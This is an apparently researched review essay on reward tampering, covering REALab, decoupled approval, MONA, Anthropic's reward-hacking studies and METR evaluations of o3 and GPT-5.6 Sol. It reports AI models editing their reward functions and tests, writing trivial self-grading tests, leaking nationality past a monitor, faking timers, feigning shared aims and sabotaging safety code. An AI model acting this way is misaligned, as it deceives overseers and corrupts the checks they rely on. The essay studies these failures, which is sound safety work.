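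An agent that does not value reward might still tamper to defend a goal it already has. Quintin Pope, quoted in the essay, says an AI would probably want control of the button to prevent unwelcome changes to its values. Neither high readings on a register nor an agent's indifference to them would reveal this motive.

### The argument that advanced agents will intervene

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue for nearly the opposite conclusion in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). In an article for general readers, reprinted by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that humanity would probably not survive if someone deployed a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent.

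Cohen explained the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The box removes the problem of specifying a good goal, so any remaining trouble comes from the way the number reaches the agent.

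The agent's past experience fits two explanations equally well. In the distal model, reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, reward equals the number that the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will adopt the proximal model and try to control what the camera sees. The argument needs five assumptions:

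1. A sufficiently advanced agent can form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person can.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises when information is worth its cost.
3. The agent does not start out regarding the distal model as vastly more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the two models costs relatively little.
5. The agent's available actions make it possible to take over the world and secure its reward.

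A hypothetical example shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions interact. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.5 per step from honest work and 1 per step from controlling the camera, and forgoes one step's honest reward to run the test. If it assigns the proximal model a probability of 1%, learning the truth adds an average of 0.005 per remaining step, so the test is worthwhile when more than 100 steps remain. If the probability is one in a billion, more than a billion steps must remain.

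Cohen therefore exempts a chess program. The explanation that it gets reward for winning at chess is much simpler than one involving a planet, a computer and people who could interfere with the score, so the program has no reason to investigate. In REALab, by contrast, the reward channel is two blocks in the same room as the agent, which makes the proximal explanation easy to discover. An agent that manages people, computers and cameras has to model most of the relevant machinery anyway, so Cohen expects it to take the proximal explanation seriously.

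The predicted catastrophe depends on the last assumption. An agent whose reward is almost guaranteed can still raise its probability slightly by preventing more kinds of interference, including a comet strike. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would compete with people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food. REALab provides no evidence about this, since its agents could control only objects in a simulated room.

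### Where the two arguments part

Cohen accepts that a policy can perform some narrow tasks without reasoning about what earns reward. He claims that an agent doing general work will have to find out what people want as it goes along, and that the best-performing agents will therefore test hypotheses about what they want. The agent need not think of the signal as reward. An assistant might treat the words "that's great" as the sign of success, which could give it a motive to interfere with what its microphone picks up.

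Turner compares training to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants without making descendants their main goal. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and acts only through real lives. For instance, it has not had time to adapt human behaviour to sperm banks. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate new situations and train its policy on them in advance.

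This is a serious answer to the red-object example. Selection cannot distinguish reward from things that always accompany it, but the algorithm could simulate situations in which they occur separately. If it simulated rooms in which moving a register yields more reward than gathering apples, it could train a policy to prefer the register. Whether that happens depends on which situations the algorithm simulates and how it scores them, so Cohen's reply makes reward-seeking more plausible but not inevitable.

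Cohen also expects advanced agents to recover from mistaken goals. Suppose an agent always finds a rewarded star on the right side of the screen and learns to go right. When the star appears on the left, a capable agent should act on the more plausible explanation of its past rewards and correct itself after seeing the result. But it can do this only if it still observes reward. *Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between an agent whose training stops at deployment, which then optimises only its actions, and a continual learner, which keeps learning from feedback while it acts.

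Which account is right could therefore depend on the system. Turner's rubbish-clearing robot has acquired its aims before it learns about the button, while Cohen's agent keeps treating incoming signals as evidence about its goal. An experiment could train agents with the register out of reach, then place it within reach, with learning switched off for some agents and left on for others. If small agents ignored the register, that would fit Turner's account but not refute Cohen's, which applies only to agents advanced enough to form and test hypotheses about their reward.

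Cohen thinks his assumptions can be avoided, and he says he has designed an agent that violates the second. He also proposes keeping the agent and its operator together in a sealed room, where the agent can optimise only the reward it receives before the operator leaves. A simpler remedy is to give the agent a short horizon. He finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world if it cares only about the next hour's reward, though he warns that it might spend an hour and a half breaking the clock that ends the hour.

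Decoupled approval trains agents only for the current step, which would remove the reason to give up reward now for an experiment that increases reward later. An agent that had come to value its readings would still have a reason to tamper, because one act of tampering can raise the reading within the same step.

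## Why the work largely stopped after 2021

Researchers could have tested several of these disagreements in REALab by moving the registers or replacing them with another kind. No such study seems to have followed, and the two papers of November 2020 appear to contain the only published experiments on the platform. Research on tampering continued, but in other test environments and mostly with other remedies.

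### The publication record

Work on tampering appeared nearly every year from 2017 to 2021, much of it from DeepMind. Between the gridworlds and REALab, some of the same researchers turned to causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. A post from this period, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, applied them to the rocks-and-diamonds world. The agent's first action can affect its later rewards through two kinds of path. One runs through the state of the world, as when the agent pushes a diamond into the goal area, which is how designers want it to earn reward. The other runs through the reward function, which the agent can change.

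When Uesato and colleagues cited the theoretical analysis of reward tampering in 2020, it was a preprint by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. Everitt and colleagues published it as a journal article in 2021, with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, two of REALab's designers, as new coauthors. But the bibliographic database dblp lists Uesato and colleagues' experimental paper on decoupled approval as a preprint, and Farquhar and colleagues still cited it as one in January 2025.

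Later authors cited the 2020 papers for their ideas but ran their own experiments elsewhere. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* groups decoupled approval with several other remedies for tampering, many of which it treats as special cases of a more general method. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* makes an argument informally and cites both papers for the formal version. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the rocks and diamonds to illustrate its section on reward tampering.

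### An internal platform

A few weeks before publication, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues shared drafts of both papers on an online forum and asked for comments. They called REALab "our internal platform" and said they had found it a useful mental model. One commenter thought the approach could lead to many desirable behaviours but was nervous about relying on "a handwritten model of what reliable feedback is".

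REALab ran on a simulator internal to DeepMind. Kumar and colleagues hoped that others would reuse the idea, but they announced no release, and no public version seems to have appeared since. Outsiders could watch videos of the agents but could not train new ones, so they could not add runs to the results in the 3D world, most of which are averages over two training runs.

The closed platform explains why nobody extended REALab, but not why so few people tested decoupled approval elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues published pseudocode for both algorithms, which require only a small change to ordinary training. Training also took modest computing power, with most agents running for 8 hours on two cores of a TPU, Google's specialised chip for machine learning. A group with its own 3D simulator could have built a pair of loose blocks and repeated the experiment.

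### The follow-up work that the papers proposed

Both papers ended with plans for further work. Kumar and colleagues wanted registers that were part of the task, so that an agent could no longer do well by ignoring them. They also wanted richer forms of corruption, and feedback channels that carried more information. Uesato and colleagues listed weaker assumptions, the effects of generalisation, more efficient use of data, and forms of feedback that demand less from the person giving it. They also hoped someone would analyse tampering incentives in imitation learning, and thought the most interesting case was one where the agent can influence the person it is copying.

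The table compares these plans with the published record.

| Proposed work | What appeared |
|---|---|
| Registers that are part of the task, richer corruption, more informative channels | No known REALab study |
| Guarantees under weaker assumptions about corruption | No known proof for decoupled approval |
| Analysis of generalisation, starting with linear function approximation | No known analysis for decoupled approval |
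| Feedback from people | Human ratings of reasoning steps in the 2022 maths paper, with no way to corrupt them |
| Ratings of larger, more natural actions | The same ratings, which treat a whole reasoning step as one action |
| Tampering incentives in imitation learning | Models trained to imitate human solutions in the same paper, with no test for tampering |

No one carried out the proposals that needed REALab or a new theorem. Researchers partly carried out those about how people could supply approval, but in experiments where tampering was impossible.

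### What the lead authors did next

Jonathan Uesato and Ramana Kumar led the decoupled approval paper and, with a third lead author, the 2022 maths paper. The maths paper compares two ways of training a language model with 70 billion parameters to solve grade-school word problems. Outcome-based training rewards the model for a correct final answer, while process-based training gives feedback on each step of the reasoning.

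The experiment resembles approval training in several ways. Each reasoning step is an action, and in one version the training procedure treats every step as a separate episode. It generates 96 candidates for the step, keeps the one that a trained network rates highest, and continues from there. This optimises the model one step at a time, as in myopic approval. The rating network learned from human annotators, who marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

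Without a rating network, the two models gave wrong final answers at similar rates, 23.5% for the model trained only on correct answers and 22.3% for the one that imitated human solutions. But among solutions with correct final answers, 19.8% of the first model's contained a reasoning error, compared with 11.4% of the second's. In one solution, the first model reached the right number after stating that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day". The reasoning error rates are noisy because human raters often disagreed, but a similar gap remained when a rating network chose among the finished solutions (12.4% against 4.4%).

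*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* repeats the argument that training on ratings of individual actions removes the incentive to change a user's preferences. It adds that penalizing such changes is a poor substitute, because designers would struggle to detect them. But it lists avoiding tampering incentives among motivations that are "yet to be empirically validated", and says the dataset is too limited to study certain safety problems.

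Maths problems are an especially poor source of evidence about tampering. A wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so training on outcomes already encourages sound reasoning. Networks trained only to predict whether the final answer would be correct agreed with human labels for individual steps 85% of the time, more often than they agreed with the labels they were trained on (77%). The paper predicts less agreement in other domains, where manipulating people may raise the score. The lead authors had previously run experiments on tampering, but in this paper it was a reason for studying something else.

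### DeepMind's summaries of its safety work

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), one of the safety team's periodic accounts of its research, covers 2023 and the first part of 2024. It names three "big bets": amplified oversight (helping people to supervise systems more capable than themselves), evaluating dangerous capabilities, and interpretability (studying what happens inside a model). It also describes causal incentives as long-running research that informs methods based on process supervision. It mentions neither REALab nor decoupled approval.

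The same is true of *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). Both summaries cover recent work, so their omission of two papers from 2020 is unsurprising. Neither reports a successor to REALab, which is more informative. By 2026 the causal work had also shifted from the incentives that a training method creates to what experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs and goals.

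In its summaries, the team explains why it gave up some other lines of research, but it gives no comparable explanation for REALab. By 2024 it had decided not to invest further in the "science of deep learning" because other work looked more promising. By 2026 it had moved most of its interpretability effort away from sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's activity into understandable parts, after getting mainly negative results on practical tasks.

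### Tampering research elsewhere

Outside DeepMind, the clearest continuation of the toy-environment approach is a simulated recommender system. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User tampering in reinforcement learning recommender systems*, trained a Q-learning algorithm to recommend political content to simulated users. The algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations. Its later recommendations were then more successful because they matched the views it had encouraged.

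This is close to the example that motivated REALab, in which an assistant makes its user easier to satisfy. REALab could not represent that example because its approver's preferences were fixed. Part of the result comes from the design, since somebody had to write simulated users whose opinions shift in response to what they see. But the algorithm still had to learn that using its early recommendations to shift those opinions was advantageous.

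Kasirzadeh and Evans also examined existing remedies for reward tampering and found them insufficient for what they call user tampering. This may be because the reward signal stays accurate. A polarised user does engage more with polarising content, so the engagement count is correct, and a method that protects the count from falsification has nothing to fix. On this reading, the recommender is a borderline case between tampering and reward gaming.

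Other researchers moved the problem to language models. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four text datasets for testing whether a detector can distinguish a good outcome from manipulated measurements that only suggest one. Decoupled approval, by contrast, was meant to work without detecting tampering. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) examined reward tampering in language models directly. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) described how a language model could influence the human preference data used to train it, since people produce that data by comparing the model's own responses.

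DeepMind also returned to toy worlds in the MONA experiments by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), which included gridworlds that represent sensor tampering. The paper's co-authors included Rohin Shah, who had reviewed decoupled approval in 2020, and David Lindner, who had co-written a 2019 workshop paper on detecting corrupted rewards. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2025), Lindner gave an agent's tampering with its own reward signal as an example of what MONA is meant to prevent.

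### Possible explanations

None of the six people who wrote the decoupled approval paper seems to have said publicly why the REALab experiments ended. Some remarks by them and their colleagues bear on possible reasons, but any link between those reasons and the decision is an inference.

Staff changes are a weak explanation for the timing. Uesato and Kumar were still listed at DeepMind when their maths paper appeared in November 2022, so they had changed subject without leaving. In a 2024 summary, Shah and colleagues listed Shane Legg, another of the six, as the safety team's executive sponsor, and Krakovna among its researchers who mentored junior colleagues. The team also grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to the time of the summary. Departures might help explain why nobody took up the platform again later, but the published record doesn't settle that.

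The cost of approval feedback probably shaped the later work. Uesato and colleagues called human feedback "typically costly" and thought their algorithms needed too much data. The maths paper used a single dataset because recruiting annotators with the right expertise was expensive. After cleaning, that dataset had 9,856 labelled steps for training, about one for every 10,000 steps that a typical REALab agent took. But the maths project used those labels to train a network that could rate any number of further steps. Cost alone is unlikely to explain why the lead authors moved away from approval, since they chose another project that depended on expensive human ratings.

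The theory may have been hard to extend. Uesato and colleagues left a guarantee under weaker assumptions to future work, and it is unknown whether they tried to prove one. A harder test environment would also have been less attractive without a theorem to predict the result, because a failure there would not have contradicted any of their claims.

Doubts about external validity are another possible explanation. Kumar and colleagues called REALab an incomplete test from the start, and Shah questioned its resets in his 2020 review. A useful comparison is Tracr, a tool that builds small artificial networks with known workings so that researchers can check interpretability methods against them. In DeepMind's 2024 summary, Shah and colleagues report that Tracr was used less than they had hoped because its networks differ greatly from trained ones. Something similar could have happened to REALab,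 though no participant has said so. However, the return of gridworlds in 2025 suggests that DeepMind's researchers saw some value in toy worlds for studying tampering.

A later change of policy at DeepMind came too late to explain why the work largely stopped after 2021. In 2026 Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team had historically favoured conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligent systems, and had avoided current priorities for Gemini, Google's main language model, partly because they "seemed poor analogies for future risks". The team had recently changed course because current models seemed similar enough to the systems that might soon accelerate AI research. If anything, its earlier preference would have favoured work like REALab.

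A turn to language models is the explanation that best fits the evidence. It matches the timing and the lead authors' next project, and it addresses a difficulty they had raised in 2020, that people would find it unnatural to rate a robot's individual motor commands. A reasoning step written in English is much easier to judge. According to the maths paper, people can directly supervise reasoning in natural language, although the paper doesn't mention any decision to leave REALab. However, after the change, the experiments could show only whether approval was practical, not whether it prevented tampering. A REALab agent could throw the block that held its rating, whereas a model writing out arithmetic could do nothing to its annotators.

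## Training experiments with language models

A language model can read and edit the code that scores it, which no REALab agent could do. It also begins reinforcement learning with some knowledge of what rewards and tests are. Since 2024 researchers have trained language models in settings that let the model influence its own feedback, though they designed most of these settings to elicit tampering.

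### From flattery to the reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns mild reward gaming will go on to tamper with its reward. They trained a language model on a curriculum of environments that allowed increasingly serious cheating. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks appear complete.

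Denison and colleagues used the last environment only for testing, so any tampering there had to carry over from training in the earlier environments. The user asked how many steps the training run had completed so far, and the model had access to what looked like its own training code, including the function that computed its reward.

The model edited the reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of these it also edited the function's tests. A control model, trained to be helpful but without the curriculum, never edited the function in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have made about 137 edits, so chance cannot explain the difference. Retraining the model not to game the earlier environments made tampering rarer, but Uuk and colleagues note that neither this retraining nor harmlessness training eliminated it.

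REALab's standard agents tampered in 78% of episodes, but this rate measures something different from the language model's 0.14%. REALab's agents had practised moving the blocks and had received higher feedback for it. The language model had never been rewarded for editing its reward function, so its rate is an estimate of how often tampering occurs before training has reinforced it.

### Alarming or reassuring?

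Denison and colleagues presented the result as proof that such generalisation is possible in principle. They acknowledged that their curriculum "seriously exaggerates the incentives for specification gaming" and said they had found no evidence of sophisticated reward tampering in the frontier models of the time. Readers still disagreed about how to interpret the number.

Some readers found it reassuring that the model hardly ever tampered, even after a curriculum the researchers had designed to lead up to tampering. Critics who read the transcripts added that some edits looked harmless, like the work of an overeager coding assistant who explains the change to the user. One critic judged that only 25% to 50% of the cases were malign, which would lower the rate to between 0.03% and 0.07%. Defenders of the paper replied that the user had asked only for a step count, and that editing the reward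 function was objectionable whatever the motive.

Others argued that a low rate is not reassuring if training continues. An act that occurs once in 728 trials would occur about 1,370 times in a million, and each rewarded occurrence makes the next more likely. On this view, even a rate of one in a million might be enough to start this reinforcement, and it hardly matters whether half the edits were benign.

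The argument from reinforcement has limits. If the edit represents a catastrophe that needs to happen only once, its initial frequency matters directly. The model cannot repeat the edit if developers keep the reward code out of its reach during training. One participant in the debate thought developers very unlikely to be careless enough to leave the code within reach.

The contrived setting is a better reason for caution than the low rate. The main result came from a single test environment, after training on a curriculum that no developer would use on purpose. In episode 39 of AXRP (2024), Evan Hubinger, one of the paper's co-authors, discussed whether the reward-editing task was valid at all. Uuk and colleagues gave the study their middle rating, "proceed with caution", on each of their three measures of validity. They consider it established that models can generalise in this way, but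 not that they would under natural conditions.

### How MONA works

The nearest successor to the approval agents of 2020 is MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced in January 2025. At each step $i$, the agent maximises

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_i, a_i) = r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the ordinary reward for the action's immediate result, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. Training ignores the rewards from all later steps. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer judges in advance that each step is good.

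MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to obtain an undeserved reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward from the last step also strengthens the steps that prepared for it. MONA prevents this, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the preparation as part of a hack, provided they see no particular merit in it.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with ideal approval, this short-sighted agent still finds the best long-term policy. If the approval comes from an imperfect expert's expected future reward, the agent does at least as well as that expert. Success in these theorems is defined by the stated reward, so they show that a myopic agent can still be competent, but its safety depends on the choice of approval.

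### Two tasks for a language model

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Each task had two steps, and the ordinary and myopic agents received the same rewards.

In the programming task, the model first wrote ten tests for a problem described in English, then wrote code to solve it. A second language model rated the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The model earned reward for code that passed its own tests. Because it had to write the tests that scored its code, the model, unlike REALab's agents, could not do the task without affecting the feedback mechanism.

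After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting the arrangement heavily. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The code passed all ten tests. Across ten training runs, ordinary agents earned high observed reward but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agents earned less observed reward and wrote better programs. They also tried hacks during training, but training did not reinforce those hacks.

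The other task was to accept or reject invented loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote each application, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and then decided using only the rewritten version. By design, cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

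Ordinary agents learned to exceed this limit by carrying information about nationality past the monitor. MONA agents scored close to 0.4. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply while the MONA agents' did not change. This confirmed that nationality was causing the ordinary agents' decisions. The result held across five training runs of each kind of agent.

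### What kept the myopic agents honest

Myopic training gives the model no incentive to prefer easy tests, but by itself it doesn't discourage them either. If easy and thorough tests earned the same rating, which kind the model wrote would depend on its existing habits. David Lindner, a co-author, told AXRP that the rating model probably rated thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. He thought this difference was the main reason the MONA agents avoided trivial tests. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

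Lindner defended the imperfect rater as a fair stand-in for a person, who might not spot the hack but would find ten identical tests odd. That is plausible, but it means the experiment does not separate the effect of myopia from that of the rater's slight disapproval. The same rater did not stop the ordinary agents from hacking, however, so its mild preference was enough only when later rewards did not favor the hack.

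Gemini was already good at simple programming, so Farquhar and colleagues instructed it to behave like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training. They suspect that this subtly affected exploration and learning. A penalty for long programs discouraged the model from simply listing the expected answer to each test.

Lindner conceded that nobody would really build a coding agent this way. The team had started with more complex settings, but at the time reinforcement learning over many steps often failed because the models did not explore sensible strategies. The team also abandoned an auction task in which they expected ordinary training, but not MONA, to teach two agents to collude on low bids. The agents sometimes tried collusion but never settled on it under either method, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

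### When the approver uses outcomes

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues stopped using a rating of the rewritten application as approval. Instead, they gave the text to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the loan decision, and used the resulting reward. The agent soon learned to influence the frozen copy's decisions through the text, and nationality again affected who received a loan. Optimising a single step did not help, because the approval for that step now included the later reward.

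Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways an overseer could approve an agent's actions. At the safe end, the overseer asks whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. A somewhat less restrictive option is to judge whether the action seems useful without observing what follows. At the other end, the overseer lets the agent finish the task and passes the final reward back to the earlier action, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

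An overseer's approval can also depend on the outcome if the overseer predicts it. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lindner, drew on an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo about an AI writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and predicts that the finished book will sell well, without realising that it will succeed as propaganda. Approving the paragraph then rewards the first step of a bad plan. The danger arises when the overseer foresees the good result but not the bad means, because an overseer who foresees neither has no reason to approve and one who foresees both can object. Lindner thought a person thinking a plan through was unlikely to foresee only the good result, but he agreed that a prediction market could do so.

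### The gridworld and a 2026 follow-up

In the Camera Dropbox gridworld, an agent can block a camera and push two blocks into a hole instead of the intended one. This environment allowed cleaner tests than the language tasks did. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues began with a neural network that always blocked the camera, then trained it with MONA. The network unlearned this behavior and pushed in only one block. Since it already knew the hack before this training, MONA can do more than steer exploration away from a hack.

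Another comparison showed that the method's safety came from the short horizon and its competence from the approval. Without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task, but they avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval.

A shorter horizon is not guaranteed to be safer. Lindner illustrated this with two paths, where the rewards are roughly 1, −10 and 100 on the first and −1, 10 and −100 on the second. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and collects 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and collects −91. A myopic agent may also take the first step of a hack because that step looks good for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less likely than finding a hack by planning for it.

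In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), independent researcher Nathan Heath first checked the results DeepMind had released. Ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA ended with hacking in 0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. These figures match what the original team reported, but they come from that team's own data and are not an independent replication.

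Heath also replaced the near-perfect approval with ratings from trained classifiers, which is closer to what a real project would have. In the best of these small pilot runs, the agent never hacked, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this poor performance to too little training. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that seldom gets one block into the hole has little chance of getting two in, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The approver also relied on a classifier that had learned to recognise hacked behaviour, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer does not need to recognise it.

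### MONA and decoupled approval compared

Both methods use far-sighted approval to train an agent that optimises one step at a time. The approver rates a different action in each method, so each removes a different incentive to tamper.

| | MONA | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Action that the approver rates | The action the agent takes | A query action drawn independently |
| Training signal | Immediate reward plus approval | Approval only |
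| Preparing to corrupt later feedback | No incentive | No incentive |
| Corrupting the present step's feedback | Incentive remains | No incentive, if the corruption adds equally to every rating |
| Requirement for the approver | Must not use the action's observed outcome | Must rank actions correctly |
| Experiments | Two language tasks and a gridworld | Small random worlds and REALab |

MONA resembles REALab's approval agents without decoupling, which left distant registers alone but used the ones along their route. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem likewise leaves the agent with an incentive to control the current step's reward and approval. If a single message could both answer a question and mislead the person rating it, MONA would reinforce that message.

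Single-step hacking includes both reward gaming and tampering, and decoupling addresses only tampering. In the programming task, the model sometimes gamed the reward by writing code that listed the right answer for each test instead of solving the problem. The test results were accurate, and such code would have received the same high score as an independent query, so decoupling would make no difference. Decoupling could help with tampering, for example when a message puts the rater in a generous mood, provided that the mood raises every rating equally.

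The same distinction applies to the loan variant with the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues call that approver conceptually related to decoupled approval, because the final reward comes from another agent's continuation of the task. But the approver rated the text that the agent had written. Even if it had rated an independent query, text that leaked nationality would still have led to higher reward and received higher approval. Protecting the feedback channel cannot correct this, because the approver was endorsing the wrong thing.

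In a decoupled version of MONA for language models, the model would generate two responses independently, send one into the environment and receive a rating for the other. No published experiment seems to have tested this. It would require twice as many responses, and the overseer would often have to judge a response without seeing any consequences.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest making steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate reliably, and combining MONA with methods that help people judge individual steps. For an agent that works for a day, Lindner suggested evaluating an hour's work at a time. An hour is long enough for a complete tampering plan, and this problem grows as models can do more within a step. The team did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems, for which they considered monitoring sufficient.

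### Reward hacking in Anthropic's production environments

In the studies discussed so far, researchers built the training environments themselves. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, came closer to ordinary practice by using coding environments from the company's actual model training.

The researchers started with a pretrained model and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through additional training documents or in its instructions. They then applied reinforcement learning in environments they chose because such cheating worked there. The model learned to cheat, and some of its tricks made the testing software report success regardless of what the program did. Those tricks are tampering in the sense used for REALab, though the paper calls all of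 the cheating reward hacking.

As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims, though the training had rewarded none of these behaviors. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

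The designers built in the cheating by supplying knowledge of the tricks and choosing environments with known weaknesses, so the result does not estimate how often a model would discover such tricks unaided in a normal training run. They did not build in the spread to other behaviour, but the evaluations that revealed it used constructed scenarios, and the measured rates depend on those scenarios.

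One remedy was to describe reward hacking as acceptable in the training instructions. The model still learned to hack, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not develop. The rewards and hacks were much the same with or without these instructions, which changed only what hacking meant. The proofs about decoupled approval concern which actions training makes more probable, so they cannot explain the difference in wider misbehaviour. A REALab agent could not have shown this difference, because it understood no instructions and had no other behaviour for tampering to affect.

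*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tested whether reward hacking leads to emergent misalignment outside Anthropic's production environments. The "(Some)" in its title suggests that it found only part of the original effect. Uuk and colleagues collected evidence only up to August 2025, so their ratings cover neither this study nor the original.

### The toy findings in language models

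| Finding in toy environments | Status in language models |
|---|---|
| Agents exploit exposed feedback | Confirmed in constructed settings |
| Myopic optimisation reduces tampering | Confirmed in two short tasks, by one laboratory |
| Decoupling reduces it further | Never tested |
| Agents learn to evade a detector that penalises them | Partly confirmed |

The first of these has the widest support. Gemini learned to write worthless tests during ordinary training, and Anthropic's model learned to cheat on real ones. Africa and Ting also trained two smaller language models that graded their own work. When the grades determined the reward, the grades rose without a matching improvement in the work. The evidence is weaker for models that have never been trained where tampering could increase their reward. The main figure for that case is the 0.14% tampering rate reported by Denison and colleagues,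 whose model had already been trained on a curriculum of related cheating.

The support for myopia is narrower. Farquhar and colleagues compared agents with identical rewards, which REALab did not do, so the shorter horizon is a more convincing explanation for the difference. But both language tasks had only two steps, and a single cut between them separated the preparation from the payoff. A task with hundreds of steps has many more points where preparation can look useful in its own right. Lindner pointed out that ordinary training on human preferences usually optimises one response at a time, so it is already close to MONA. The known failures of such training, such as flattering users, happen within a single response.

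No experiment with language models has tested decoupled approval, so the only results on it are still those from 2020. An informative test would have to use a model that can influence the rating of its current response, and compare influence that raises all ratings with influence that favours one kind of response.

The loan task seems to repeat REALab's finding about detectors, but a mistake in one experiment complicates the comparison. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so training rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet the agents behaved much as before. The team suspects that Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality and that this affected what it explored. Training did produce agents that got past a monitor, but they may not have learned to do so from the penalty. The evidence that the penalty taught evasion was better in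 REALab, where agents moved a single block when there was no detector and changed their technique when there was one.

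## Tampering observed in frontier systems

In most of those training studies, researchers deliberately gave the model a chance to tamper. People who test a model's abilities want an accurate score, and they often explicitly forbid shortcuts. Commercial models have interfered with their scoring in such tests anyway, and in July 2026 one of these tests led to an attack on another company. These cases provide a rough check on inferences from toy environments about capable agents.

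### Altering the timer

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, evaluated an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in 2025. OpenAI (2025) summarised the results in o3's system card, a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. METR detected attempts at reward hacking in roughly 1% of all task attempts, but the rate varied between tasks. On a task that involved speeding up an operation on a graphics chip, METR caught the model successfully tampering with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs (21%). For example, the model replaced the timing functions so that they recorded a tiny runtime, which produced an implausibly high score.

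This is tampering in the strict sense, because the recorded time no longer reflected how fast the program ran. The agent could reach the timer, just as the agent in REALab could reach the blocks. With only 24 runs, the true rate on this task could plausibly be between about 7% and 42%, but even 7% is well above the average. The 1% figure therefore depends heavily on which tasks METR included, much as the 78% tampering rate in REALab depended on where the designers put the registers.

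*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* independently compared five models from 2024 and 2025, using adapted versions of one METR task and three other scenarios. o3 hacked by far the most, often even when the instructions told it not to. The models were also quite sensitive to the prompt, so a hacking rate measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

METR scored o3's successful hacks as zero when it estimated the model's ability. A year later, the same rule had a much larger effect on a result.

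### Three time horizons for one model

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimates this by giving the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Sol's time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

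| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

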